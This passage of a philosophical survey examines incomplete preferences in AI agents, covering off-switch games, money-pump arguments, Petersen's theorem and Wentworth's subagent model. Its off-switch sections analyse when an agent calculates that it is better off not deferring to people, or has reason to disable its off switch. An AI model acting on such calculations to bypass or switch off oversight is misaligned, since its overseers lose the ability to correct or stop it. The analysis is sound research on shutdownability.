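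Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, applies Ruth Chang's theory of hard choices to AI. He argues that machine learning always needs an objective that reduces success to a single number, and that this reduction is impossible when options are on a par. His example is a hiring algorithm that must be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and some of them conflict. Suppose 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants are suitable, and the algorithm has no other information. If it gives every man a score of 0.6 and every woman 0.4, the scores are accurate for each group, but suitable women get lower scores than suitable men. Goodman thinks people must commit to one definition, which software can then apply. He distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it, which means taking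 it without standing behind it. He calls it "unconscionable" to delegate the commitment to AI.

An algorithm can't satisfy all the conflicting definitions, but that doesn't show that they are on a par, since one of them may be better for hiring. Goodman's premise about single numbers is also too strong, as ensembles of reward models show. Wang adds that neither Goodman nor Chang specifies which AI systems they mean or offers a constructive proposal. These objections don't refute the claim that somebody who has the authority to make the commitment, and who can answer for it, should make it. That claim doesn't depend on what a machine can represent.

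Referral assumes that a suitable person is available, informed and able to decide in time. Wang's example is a self-driving car that hands every hard choice to its driver, which would be useless and dangerous. The people an agent consults may also find the options unranked. They can still vote, negotiate or commit themselves to an option. *Ethics-by-design* (Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2022) offers a framework that combines ethical theory, data and the views of those involved to help people choose an organ allocation policy.

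Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that none of these policies avoids the original problem. A system can keep a list of undominated options, but eventually it has to act on one. It must then apply an implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask for human judgement on every decision, which doesn't scale.

This description is largely right. The middle rule has the highest total only when the weight on survival is between about 0.43 and 0.57, so an agent that always chooses it acts as if it accepted such a weight. An agent that keeps the status quo acts on whatever weights the existing rule implies. But the description is less convincing as a criticism. Spizzirri believes that no weighting is correct, and if so, a permissible choice can't be faulted for using the wrong one. He also says that an agent can't claim to be aligned with human values if it chooses arbitrarily. But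 an agent that picks arbitrarily among undominated options still follows those values when it rejects the dominated ones.

The main danger is that nobody notices the weights or takes responsibility for them. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* suggests balancing the values or ranking them in order, so that the weighting behind a policy is explicit. There are too many livers to consult a committee about each one, and different officials might also give different answers to the same question. But a committee can choose λ, which settles thousands of cases at once, and every copy of the agent can apply that choice. Spizzirri would reply that a fixed rule goes out of date, since his main complaint is about specifications that stop changing in response to their effects. The committee can address this by reviewing λ regularly.

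### The off-switch game

An agent that maximises its own estimate of what people want may not refer a choice to them, because it may calculate that asking would make things worse. *The Off-Switch Game (2016)* models this problem with a robot that can act, do nothing, or propose an action and defer to a person, who either approves it or switches the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, but the robot doesn't know U. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the person approves exactly when U is at least 0, deferring is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). This is at least as high as the expected value of acting, which is that of U, and at least as high as the 0 from doing nothing. If U might be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both.

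Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering an expensive hotel for Alice. If the assistant thinks the hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to fall anywhere between −40 and 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18, because Alice would approve 60% of the time and the hotel would then be worth 30 on average. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, and asking is worth only slightly more than booking at once (40.5 compared with 40).

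Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon extend the game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their version, the person first sends the robot her choices between pairs of options. The robot uses these to estimate her utility function, then compares a new option with the status quo. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prove four results, which depend on whether her choices contain random errors and whether the robot is uncertain about her utilities.

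| | Robot certain | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes no errors | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Person makes random errors | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

Suppose the robot knows that the new option is worth 1 more than the status quo, and the person judges each option with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. She will then choose the new option about 76% of the time, so deferring to her gains 0.76 on average, while acting gains 1. Now suppose the robot is unsure of the difference, and its belief is a bell curve with a mean of 1. Acting still gains 1 on average. If the belief's standard deviation is 2, deferring gains about 1.26, so the robot defers. If it is 0.5, deferring gains about 0.80, so the robot acts.

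A penalty for communicating weakens deference further. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a person who makes no errors. An uncertain robot defers only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise an agent for sending them messages. An operator running thousands of copies will be tempted to penalise messages because of the many interruptions.

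They also simulated the game 1,000 times, each time generating a random utility function and giving the robot 30 noisy preferences to learn from. They compared four ways of learning. One, which they liken to an ordinary neural network, produced a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty, and the robot using it never deferred. The other three represented uncertainty with varying accuracy and led to fairly similar decisions, with the most accurate method coming closest to the optimal ones. The first result follows from the theorem, so the more useful finding is that even a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none. The simulations didn't test unranked options, because every simulated person had a single utility function.

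### When forced choices look like errors

Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person with two utility functions who must choose between options that the functions rank differently. They assume that she combines the functions with a weight that varies slightly from one occasion to the next. The probability that she picks x over y is then approximately

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / (τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|) ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are x's advantages over y on the two functions, t is her average weight on the first function, and τ measures how much the weight varies. The function Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value.

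Suppose she weighs survival and equal access equally on average, and τ is 0.1. She will choose the local rule over the national rule half the time, and over the middle rule about 24% of the time. But she will always choose a new rule over the local rule if it is half a point better on both scales. She reverses herself only when her aims conflict. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as errors. By the earlier result, if the robot is also certain of her utilities, it will never defer to her. Forcing people to choose between unranked options therefore makes them look unreliable in the data, which weakens the agent's reason to consult them.

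The proposed remedy is to let people leave options unranked. The robot then evaluates each action on both utility functions, and the person keeps the status quo unless the new option is better. Under these assumptions, if the person makes no errors, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain. If she makes errors, deferring is always dominated when the robot is certain, and may or may not be dominated when it is uncertain.

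The result for certain robots and people who make errors seems to need the stricter of the two tests, which requires an option to be best on at least one utility function. If the person chooses at random between rules that score (9, 2) and (6, 6), the average score lies between them on both scales, so it is not worse than either by the Pareto test.

The conclusion that deferring is never dominated is also weaker than the conclusion that it is optimal. Suppose the local rule is in force, and a robot that knows both utility functions exactly is considering the middle rule. If it asks, the person keeps the local rule because the middle rule isn't better on both scales, and the outcome is (9, 2). If it acts without asking, the outcome is (6, 6). These outcomes are unranked, so maximality permits the robot to act without asking her. Letting people report gaps removes a reason not to ask, but the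 robot still needs a reason to ask. Benavoli and colleagues say that the robot remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, which amounts to a status-quo rule. Designers who want the agent to consult people must add either that status-quo rule or a rule that always selects deferring when it is permissible.

### Doubts about deference

Neth argues that even the original case for deference is fragile. In the earlier example, the assistant is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. If her answer has a probability ε of misrepresenting what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and booking without asking is worth 40. The assistant therefore does better not to ask if more than about 1.2% of answers are misleading. With the wider range of −40 to 60, asking remains worthwhile until about 31% are misleading. So the more confident agent stops deferring at a lower rate of misleading answers. In the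 liver example, the person chose the local rule over the middle one 24% of the time. A confident agent that read those choices as errors would have ample reason to stop consulting her.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. If 2% of answers are misleading, the assistant is willing to hear Alice's answer but will book the hotel whatever it is. Other agents may not want to listen. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that use sets of probabilities sometimes prefer to avoid information. Designers who adopt such sets to represent gaps may therefore lose part of the formal argument for asking people.

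In response to such criticisms, Benavoli and colleagues say that an agent can learn a person's incomplete preferences using ordinary, precise probabilities, so representing gaps in those preferences doesn't require imprecise ones. They also include human error in the model from the start, and argue that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty. These are good answers about how an agent should learn, but they don't restore the guarantee, because in Benavoli and colleagues' own results, whether the agent defers depends on the numbers when people err.

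Those numbers include the agent's initial beliefs, or prior. Researchers proposed uncertain objectives because nobody knows how to write down the correct reward function. Neth points out that the correct prior is presumably just as hard to specify, and that the agent's behaviour depends on its prior once signals can mislead. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an earlier version of the work by Benavoli and colleagues, acknowledges that people and machines are unlikely to share a known prior in practice, and asks whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring.

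*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) identifies another weakness of deference. An agent can always defer to a perfectly rational person who has all the information, but if each sees only part of the situation, the agent may have a reason to disable its off switch. An allocation agent is in this position when it has run simulations the committee hasn't seen. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, separately examines what happens when several agents interact, which one agent's deference doesn't settle.

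Neth accepts that an agent might still defer nearly all the time, but replies that a single failure can do irreversible damage and that misleading signals are too common for us to assume failures will be rare. The risk grows with the number of copies. If an agent bypasses its overseers in one case out of 1,000, then 10,000 copies facing one case each will do so about ten times. Designers therefore have good reason to always require referral for irreversible changes, rather than let each copy calculate whether asking is worthwhile.

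## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be exploited?

An agent can follow maximality in every choice and still do badly overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem that a series of choices can serve someone's concerns poorly even though each choice seems to serve them well. For agents with preferential gaps, the standard example is a money pump, in which the agent's preferences allow each choice but the series leaves it with something worse than it could have had.

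### Two permissible steps to a worse result

Suppose a city can sign a contract for new clinics today (A). If it waits, it must choose next month between building preschools (B) and building the same clinics at a higher price, with shorter opening hours (A−). The first score below is the welfare of patients, and the second is the welfare of families with young children.

| Option | Patients | Families |
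|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| A− | 9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |

The city uses the Pareto ranking, so A is better than A−, and B is unranked against both. Waiting could lead to B, which is not worse than A, so the city may wait. Next month the city may choose A−, because A− is unranked against B. Both choices are permissible, but together they leave the patients with a point less welfare than A would have, without helping anybody.

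In the version that gives money pumps their name, the agent gives a trader A in exchange for B, then gives B back in exchange for A−, which is A minus a fee that the trader keeps.

If the city chose once from all three options, maximality would rule out A−, because A is better. With two choices, the city can end up with A− because A is no longer available when it makes the second one. This is the failure of beta described earlier.

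The city is allowed to take the wasteful course, but it could also sign today, or wait and build the preschools, and waste nothing. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls such a pump non-forcing and thinks it makes a poor scheme for a trader, who may end up having only swapped B for A. But a public service should worry about waste whether or not anyone profits from it. If 10,000 copies of an agent each faced this problem and tossed a fair coin at every step, about 2,500 would end up with A−.

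### The pump against cyclic preferences

An agent with cyclic preferences is in a worse position. In Gustafsson's example, a professor prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. She holds contract A. The dean charges her $20 for each of three swaps, first A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with her original contract and is $60 poorer.

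A professor who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid being exploited in this version. She can see that accepting the second will lead her to accept the third, so she stops after the first and keeps C. But the dean can reorder the offers so that foresight doesn't help.

1. He first offers to let her keep A and end the discussion for $20.
2. If she refuses, he offers to swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for C.

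She would accept the third offer because she prefers C to A. Her choice at the second offer is therefore between B and C, and she would take B. Her choice at the first is then between B and A minus $20. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, her preferences require her to pay at the first offer, even though she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three.

Gustafsson extends this pump to cycles of any length. An agent that followed the principle Sakamoto criticises, which ranks six allocations in a cycle, could be exploited in the same way if a small fee didn't reverse any of its preferences. The city's preferences contain no cycle, so showing that they are irrational would require a different argument.

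### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson seeks a money pump in which an agent with incomplete preferences has no permissible way to avoid exploitation. He first argues that the city should not have waited.

1. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Waiting and then choosing A− is therefore an irrational sequence of choices.
2. If a sequence is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
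3. Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. By next month A is gone, and the city has no preference between B and A−, so choosing A− is not irrational.
4. The irrational choice must therefore have been to wait.
5. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later. Waiting is therefore irrational even if the city goes on to choose B.

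On this argument, an agent must never give up an option if that would leave it choosing between a worse version of that option and an alternative it doesn't prefer to the original. A city that follows this rule signs today, so the first money pump can't hurt it, but a longer one can.

Let A−− be a still worse version of the clinics, at (8, 0), and let B− be a worse version of the preschools, at (0, 9). The city starts with A and receives up to four offers, one at a time. The offers stop once it accepts one, and it keeps A if it refuses all four. We can predict what the city will do by starting with the last offer and working back.

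| Offer | What may follow a refusal | What the cautious city does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A− | A−− or B | Accepts, because refusing may lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better |
| 2. A−− | B | Accepts or refuses |
| 3. B | A or B− | Accepts, for the same reason as at offer 1 |
| 4. B− | A | Accepts or refuses |

The city therefore accepts the first offer and ends up at (9, 0), although refusing four times would have left it at (10, 0). Gustafsson concludes that the city's incomplete preferences are irrational.

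The argument also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so that if a gap can remain when one option is made slightly worse, a gap can also remain when the other is made slightly worse instead. It assumes that the series of offers is possible, and that preferences are irrational in every situation if they force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation. Given this last premise, the fact that hardly anyone will ever face such a money pump doesn't weaken the argument.

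Most of the dispute is about the third step, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. In its favour, the city can no longer choose A once it has turned A down. B and A− would have the same effects on patients and families if A had never been available, so it is hard to see why the history should matter. But if the history may matter, the city can refuse to consider A− because it gave up A, and the argument fails at this step.

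The fifth step is also doubtful. Suppose the city always breaks ties in favour of schools and is certain it will choose B next month. Waiting then amounts to exchanging A for B, and since the city has no preference between them, it seems wrong to call that exchange irrational. Gustafsson recognises the puzzle and replies that none of his premises becomes less plausible when the agent is certain of its later choice. He suspects that people find waiting acceptable here because they think it would be irrational for the city to break its tie-breaking rule, a claim the third step denies. But the city needs only good evidence that it will follow the rule, whether or not it believes that breaking the rule would be irrational.

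### Keeping to a plan

Resolute choice means making a plan and keeping to it. If the city plans to refuse all four offers and does so, it keeps A. Gustafsson considers six versions of this reply and rejects them all.

On the most demanding version, an agent follows its plan even when it now prefers something else. The professor would have to refuse C at the last offer, although she prefers it to A. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences already reflect everything she cares about. On another version, she changes her preferences to fit the plan. But if she can escape only by giving up her original preferences, that suggests something was wrong with them. On a third, she makes herself unable to depart from the plan. Binding herself this way is an extra option at the start, and the dean could design a pump that makes it too expensive. On two more versions, she cares about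 keeping to plans or about not being pumped. Gustafsson replies that caring about these things for their own sake means caring about sunk costs.

The remaining version, which he calls the Conservative Approach, is to keep to a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help the professor, who does prefer to depart. But the city can follow it at every step on its way to A. Of the options it refuses, it prefers A to A− and A−−, and has no preference between A and either B or B−.

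Gustafsson objects that it would not be irrational for the city to abandon the plan at the last offer. The city never preferred A to B−. When it made the plan, its only reason to avoid B− was that B was available and better, and B is no longer available by the last offer.

This objection shows at most that the city may abandon its plan. If it reliably keeps to the plan, it ends up at (10, 0), while a city that follows Gustafsson's premises ends up at (9, 0). On those premises, the first city made an irrational refusal at some point, yet its patients are better off. Gustafsson could reply that a habit of keeping to plans doesn't make the underlying preferences rational, which is fair if we want to know which preferences are rational. The reply matters less to an engineer who wants to know whether an agent will waste resources, because the habit can be built into software.

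### Never taking less than you turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who hopes to use preferential gaps to keep AI agents shutdownable, proposes that they never choose an option worse than one they previously turned down. In the first pump, a city that waits has turned down A, so it cannot choose A− and builds the preschools instead. In the longer pump, a city that refuses B cannot then accept B−, so it keeps A. A city that refuses the first offer cannot accept A−− at the second. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to A or B, so the city has no reason to settle for A−.

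The policy never makes an agent act against a preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which offers are coming, and plans ahead. Suppose the agent turns down X and goes on to a choice between Y and Z. The policy could make the agent act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and the agent preferred Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, by transitivity, and an agent that plans ahead wouldn't have turned down X for a choice between two worse options.

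To follow the policy, an agent has to remember what it turned down. This is easy for one program with a log, but harder for a public service that runs many copies. If one copy lets the first contract lapse and another, with no record of this, chooses between B and A−, the service can end up with A− even though both copies followed the policy.

The policy can also look unfair to the people affected. Two cities with the same budget and the same values might each face a choice between B and A−. The city that was never offered A may still build the clinics. The one that passed up A must build the preschools, so its patients get nothing because the city earlier turned down something better for them. The city can reply that A− was the only one of the three results that was worse than another. This is true of its choices taken as a whole, but it does little to console patients who get 0 when they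 could have had 9.

### Petersen's theorem

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), proves a more general result about rules of this kind. An agent is invulnerable in Petersen's sense if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss and the rule it follows never permits one. The proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies Bradley's strong maximality to whole plans and adds a condition about the past. An agent may follow a plan if

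- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no acceptable plan that was available earlier was better than it.

In the first pump, B and A− both meet the first condition next month, but only B meets the second, because A was available earlier and is better than A−. The second condition only narrows down the plans that the first allows, so the agent never has to act against its preferences.

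When the agent knows exactly which choices it will face, the proof requires only that its preferences be Suzumura consistent. Such an agent can reach every result that was strongly maximal at the start, and no others. It therefore never ends up with A− when it could have had A.

Petersen also shows that planning ahead isn't enough without the second condition. An agent can't predict its later choice by working backwards if it will have no preference between the options. Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into one version for each choice the agent might later make, solving each version, and comparing the solutions. Petersen proves that an agent using this method with ordinary strong maximality can still end up with a worse result than it could have had, but that Dynamic Strong Maximality prevents this.

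An agent without foresight can't be forced into a loss if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that they contain no cycle with a strict preference, because a forced loss requires such a cycle. In the four-offer pump, a city without foresight would refuse A− and A−− because it already has something better. It could still lose later by refusing B and then accepting B−, but nothing would force it to. Gustafsson's pump extracts a guaranteed payment only from an agent that looks ahead and takes his precaution.

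The theorem also covers chance events. Suppose a coin toss decides which pair of projects the city can choose from, and the projects have the prizes from Hare's puzzle. The city chooses between A+ (11, 1) and B (0, 10) if the coin lands heads, and between B+ (1, 11) and A (10, 0) if it lands tails.

| Plan | Average for patients | Average for families |
|---|---|---|
| A+ on heads, B+ on tails | 6 | 6 |
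| A+ on heads, A on tails | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| B on heads, B+ on tails | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| B on heads, A on tails | 5 | 5 |

Both pairs are unranked, so a city that waited for the coin to land and then applied maximality might follow the last plan. Petersen's rule forbids that plan from the start because the first plan is better on average for both groups. The rule permits the other three plans.

With chance events, the result needs stronger conditions.

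- The agent evaluates a plan by averaging over the possible events, using each of its utility functions. Petersen calls this Material Planning.
- Its ranking of plans doesn't change as events unfold.
- It has a single probability for each event.
- The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This would fail if a builder offered a discount only after predicting how the city would respond. An agent that uses backward induction with Petersen's rule doesn't need this condition.

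The first condition excludes anyone who agrees with Schoenfield that averages don't matter when the agent is certain the outcomes will be unranked. The third excludes agents that represent uncertainty with sets of probabilities. The second may fail for a city whose council changes at an election, or for an AI system that developers retrain between two choices. Completing the preferences wouldn't solve this, because an agent that ranks everything can also trade A away in March and pay to get it back in April if its ranking changes in between.

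An agent that fails to foresee an option may also find later that it could have done better by taking another path. Petersen points out that this happens to agents with complete preferences too, and attributes it to the agent's limited knowledge rather than to gaps in its preferences. *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, a later paper by Petersen listed on PhilPeople, examines how permissive a choice rule can be when preferences are incomplete but transitive.

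The theorem guarantees only that an agent avoids losses by its own standards. If the city's software had a preferential gap between A and A−, it could choose A− without breaking Petersen's rule, and the patients would still lose a point. The rule protects the people affected only if the agent prefers one outcome to another whenever the social ordering ranks the first higher.

### Is completeness rational, or just likely?

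Gustafsson argues that rationality requires complete preferences. In AI safety, people more often use money pumps to predict that capable agents will have complete preferences. Bales (2023) sets out the usual reasoning in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* and traces it to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this reasoning, an agent that violates any axiom of expected utility theory can be exploited. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, and competent systems avoid exploitation, so advanced systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

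Bales shows that this argument fails for the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a money pump that makes every agent violating the axiom accept a sure loss. In the closest attempt, an agent might pay a penny to avoid a risk, whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1% or smaller. This may be unwise, but the agent avoids a risk each time it pays.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds as an argument about AI, though he doesn't defend this in detail, and he notes that Thornley disagrees. This is partly because Bales treats preferences as dispositions to choose and wants a model that predicts behaviour, while Thornley asks whether the system will really decide by maximising expected utility. An agent that never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down might come to behave as if some of the gaps in its preferences were filled, a process known as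 trammelling.

Thornley also objects that people cite theorems which don't establish the prediction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete preferences. Deriving a claim about future AI systems from either theorem requires further premises, which differ from the ones Gustafsson needs.

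| Premise | Rationality requires completeness | Capable AI agents will have complete preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly paying for what one could have kept is irrational | Needed | Not needed, but such losses must be costly enough for developers or training to eliminate |
| Past refusals have no bearing on what an agent may choose now | Needed | Needed only as a prediction that agents will ignore their past refusals |
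| A pump that is merely possible counts against the preferences | Needed | Not needed, but agents must meet pumps, or problems like them, often enough to matter |
| Agents will avoid losses by filling their gaps, not by adopting a policy like Thornley's | Not needed | Needed |

Whether rationality requires complete preferences is a separate question from whether AI agents will have them. People might build agents with incomplete preferences even if rationality requires complete ones, and training might produce agents with complete preferences even if incomplete ones are rational.

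The last premise in the table seems the weakest part of the prediction. The city would need an exact rate of exchange between patients' welfare and families' to fill the gaps in its preferences, and it may have good reason not to adopt one. Thornley's policy instead requires a record of the options the city has turned down. A designer who wants to keep the gaps would presumably choose that policy. Training that rewards only results doesn't specifically favor keeping them, so we can't predict from money pumps alone whether a trained agent would have them.

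Rejecting the argument for completeness also weakens some of Gustafsson's other conclusions, because his arguments for transitivity and for the stronger versions of independence use completeness as a premise. His arguments against cycles don't rely on it, even when the cycle combines strict preferences with indifference. Ruling out those cycles amounts to requiring Suzumura consistency, which is the main condition of Petersen's theorem, so an agent with incomplete preferences still has Gustafsson's reasons to satisfy that condition.

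## Does avoiding exploitation force an agent to complete its preferences?

Petersen's rule protects an agent from money pumps, but it sometimes forces the agent to take a particular one of two options when it has no preference between them. If this happened often enough, the agent would behave as if its preferences were complete, and designers who wanted them to be incomplete would have gained little. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth first argued that an agent can have incomplete preferences without wasting anything, and later that such preferences tend to become complete.

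### An agent as a committee

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth models an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto over any change that lowers its utility. Suppose a committee of two is choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni and is indifferent to mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and is indifferent to pepperoni. The committee will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with either topping, and will swap any of these for a pizza with both. But the first member vetoes swapping pepperoni for mushroom, and the second vetoes the reverse, so a committee that has one of these pizzas keeps it when offered the other.

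This is a multi-utility representation with the extra rule that disagreement preserves the status quo. Wentworth points out that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. With finitely many options, a finite committee is enough, and two members are enough for the pizzas. He contrasts the committee, which has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom, with a single utility function that ranks one above the other, as if the agent had a preference nobody had yet discovered.

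What the committee ends up with depends on where it started. Wentworth considers this an advantage of the model, because some real systems also depend on their history. Past trades determine how wealth is spread among the traders in a market, so two markets with the same prices may respond differently to the same offer. Such a market doesn't waste resources, even though no single utility function describes it.

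Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead defines an agent as lacking a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. He objects to the status-quo reading because some choices have no obvious status quo. For instance, a committee ordering its first pizza of the evening has no earlier choice to keep.

### The contract

Wentworth's model left out uncertainty, which he called a wide-open problem. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that when trades are uncertain, the subagents would do better to give up some of their vetoes in advance.

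Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to bring the committee a pepperoni pizza or a mushroom pizza. If it brings pepperoni, the waiter will offer to swap it for mushroom. If it brings mushroom, he will offer to swap it for pepperoni with extra cheese, which both members like better than ordinary pepperoni. The pepperoni lover gives ordinary pepperoni a score of 10, pepperoni with extra cheese 11, and mushroom 0. The mushroom lover gives them 0, 1, and 10.

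| Plan | Possible results (50% each) | Pepperoni lover's average | Mushroom lover's average | Completion that would recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Pepperoni or mushroom | 5 | 5 | None |
| Swap only pepperoni | Mushroom either way | 0 | 10 | Mushroom at the top |
| Swap only mushroom | Pepperoni, with or without extra cheese | 10.5 | 0.5 | Mushroom at the bottom |
| Accept both swaps | Mushroom, or pepperoni with extra cheese | 5.5 | 5.5 | Mushroom in the middle |

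If the members consider each offer when it arrives, one of them vetoes it and they end up with the first plan. The last plan is better for both of them, because the chance of mushroom is still 50% and any pepperoni pizza they get has extra cheese. So before the pizza arrives, both members would sign a contract to accept either swap. The contract has to be binding, because once a mushroom pizza is on the table, the mushroom lover would rather keep it.

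The last column of the table shows that a committee that honours the contract behaves like an agent that ranks mushroom above ordinary pepperoni and below pepperoni with extra cheese. A single agent that gave the pepperoni lover's scores a weight between 45% and 50% would make the same choices. The original policy of refusing both swaps doesn't fit any completion, because it would require ordinary pepperoni to be at least as good as mushroom, and mushroom to be at least as good as pepperoni with extra cheese.

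In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth states the argument more generally. Suppose an agent prefers A2 to A1 but has no preference between B1 and either of them. It can commit to turning some A1 outcomes into B1 and some B1 outcomes into A2, at rates that keep the overall chance of B1 the same. For example, if the chances are 10% for pepperoni with extra cheese, 40% for ordinary pepperoni and 50% for mushroom, the committee can accept the swap from ordinary pepperoni to mushroom 75% of the time and the swap from mushroom to pepperoni with extra cheese 60% of the time. Each swap then moves 30 percentage points, so the chances become 40%, 10% and 50%, and both members' averages rise from 5.1 to 5.4. If the committee accepted every swap, the mushroom lover's average would fall to 4.6, so he would refuse to sign.

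Petersen replies that a group of bargaining subagents isn't the same as a single agent whose preferences have gaps. That is true, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on bargaining, because a single agent that averages over two utility functions has the same reason to prefer the last plan to the first.

The argument depends on how the agent evaluates gambles. Whichever pizza arrives, the swap exchanges it for one unranked against it, so the choice between the first and last plans has the structure of Hare's puzzle. The last plan stochastically dominates the first and is preferable on most of the views discussed earlier. Someone who agrees with Schoenfield could refuse both swaps without being irrational.

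### Does the argument depend on short-sightedness?

Thornley replies that Wentworth and Lorell assume a short-sighted veto rule, and that agents with gaps in their preferences can follow other rules. Petersen similarly says, in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, that the committee looks only one step ahead, treats any later choice as if it had some default result, and gives up what it has only for something it prefers.

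The effect is clearest when there is no uncertainty. Suppose the committee has an ordinary pepperoni pizza. The waiter offers to swap it for mushroom, and will then offer to swap the mushroom for pepperoni with extra cheese. A short-sighted committee vetoes the first swap and never gets the extra cheese. If the members look ahead, they can see that they all prefer the final pizza to the one they have, so they can accept both swaps without changing their preferences about mushroom.

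Thornley argues that Wentworth and Lorell face a dilemma. If an agent foresees the trades, it can choose among whole plans and avoid the dominated ones without filling any gaps in its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, it has no reason to fill the gaps, because it doesn't know they will leave it worse off.

The first half of the dilemma is right about the agent's preferences, but much of what Wentworth says about behaviour still holds. In the restaurant, an agent that chooses among whole plans rejects the first plan, and the three that remain are those that are optimal under some completion of its preferences. To plan ahead, the agent only needs to know the probabilities of the trades, as the committee does.

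The second half considers only the agent's own reasons. An agent that foresees nothing won't decide to fill the gaps in its preferences, but a training process that rewards results could still favour agents that act as if they had filled them. Wentworth's 2019 article already appeals to such pressures, including evolution and market competition. These pressures work against wasteful behaviour whether or not the system recognises the waste, but a rule like Petersen's would meet them as well as a complete ordering would.

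### What counts as trammelling

Petersen introduced the word "trammelling" for the worry that an agent's choices over time will fill its gaps in practice. He means that the set of options an agent may choose shrinks as a result of repeated choice. More precisely, an agent is trammelled with respect to X and Y if three conditions hold:

- it has a preferential gap between X and Y, and both are available;
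- considered apart from its plans and past choices, it may choose either;
- because of those plans or choices, it may now choose only one.

The city in the first money pump meets these conditions. It has no preference between the preschools (B) and the more expensive clinics (A−), but once it has given up the original clinics (A), Petersen's rule permits only B. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley accepts that agents that keep to a plan get trammelled in money pumps. He calls this a "functional" completing of preferences, since the agent acts as if it were indifferent between A and B and preferred both to A−. But the agent may lack some of the dispositions that usually go with a preference. For example, a city that always chooses B over A− after turning down A might still refuse to pay anything to raise its chances of getting B instead of A−.

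### When gaps survive

Whether trammelling occurs in Petersen's sense depends on what the agent knows about the choices ahead. Petersen argues that if the agent knows them all, or can assign probabilities to them, no trammelling occurs beyond what its initial choice of plan already contained. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, because it is carrying out the plan it picked. That doesn't show that it preferred hay, since it could have picked the water.

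This part of the case is a conceptual argument rather than a theorem. Petersen sets aside chance events and proves results for agents that discover choices they hadn't considered at all. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew it could reach, no trammelling occurs, meaning that any outcome it was permitted to aim for at the start remains permitted when it comes within reach.

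New outcomes can cause trammelling. Suppose the city believes its choice between A and B is final, and it chooses B. It then learns that it could still build A− instead. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids A−, because the city knowingly passed up A, which is better. The city could not have planned for this, since it didn't know the second choice was coming.

Petersen shows that this process has a limit if outcomes fall into separate classes and the agent ranks all outcomes within a class but none across classes. Suppose there are three plans for clinics, two for preschools and one for a park, and each kind of project is a class. The rule excludes an option only when the agent could have had something better. Nothing is better than the best plan in each class, so the rule can never exclude any of those three plans. However many choices the agent makes, it may still choose freely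 among at least as many options as there are classes.

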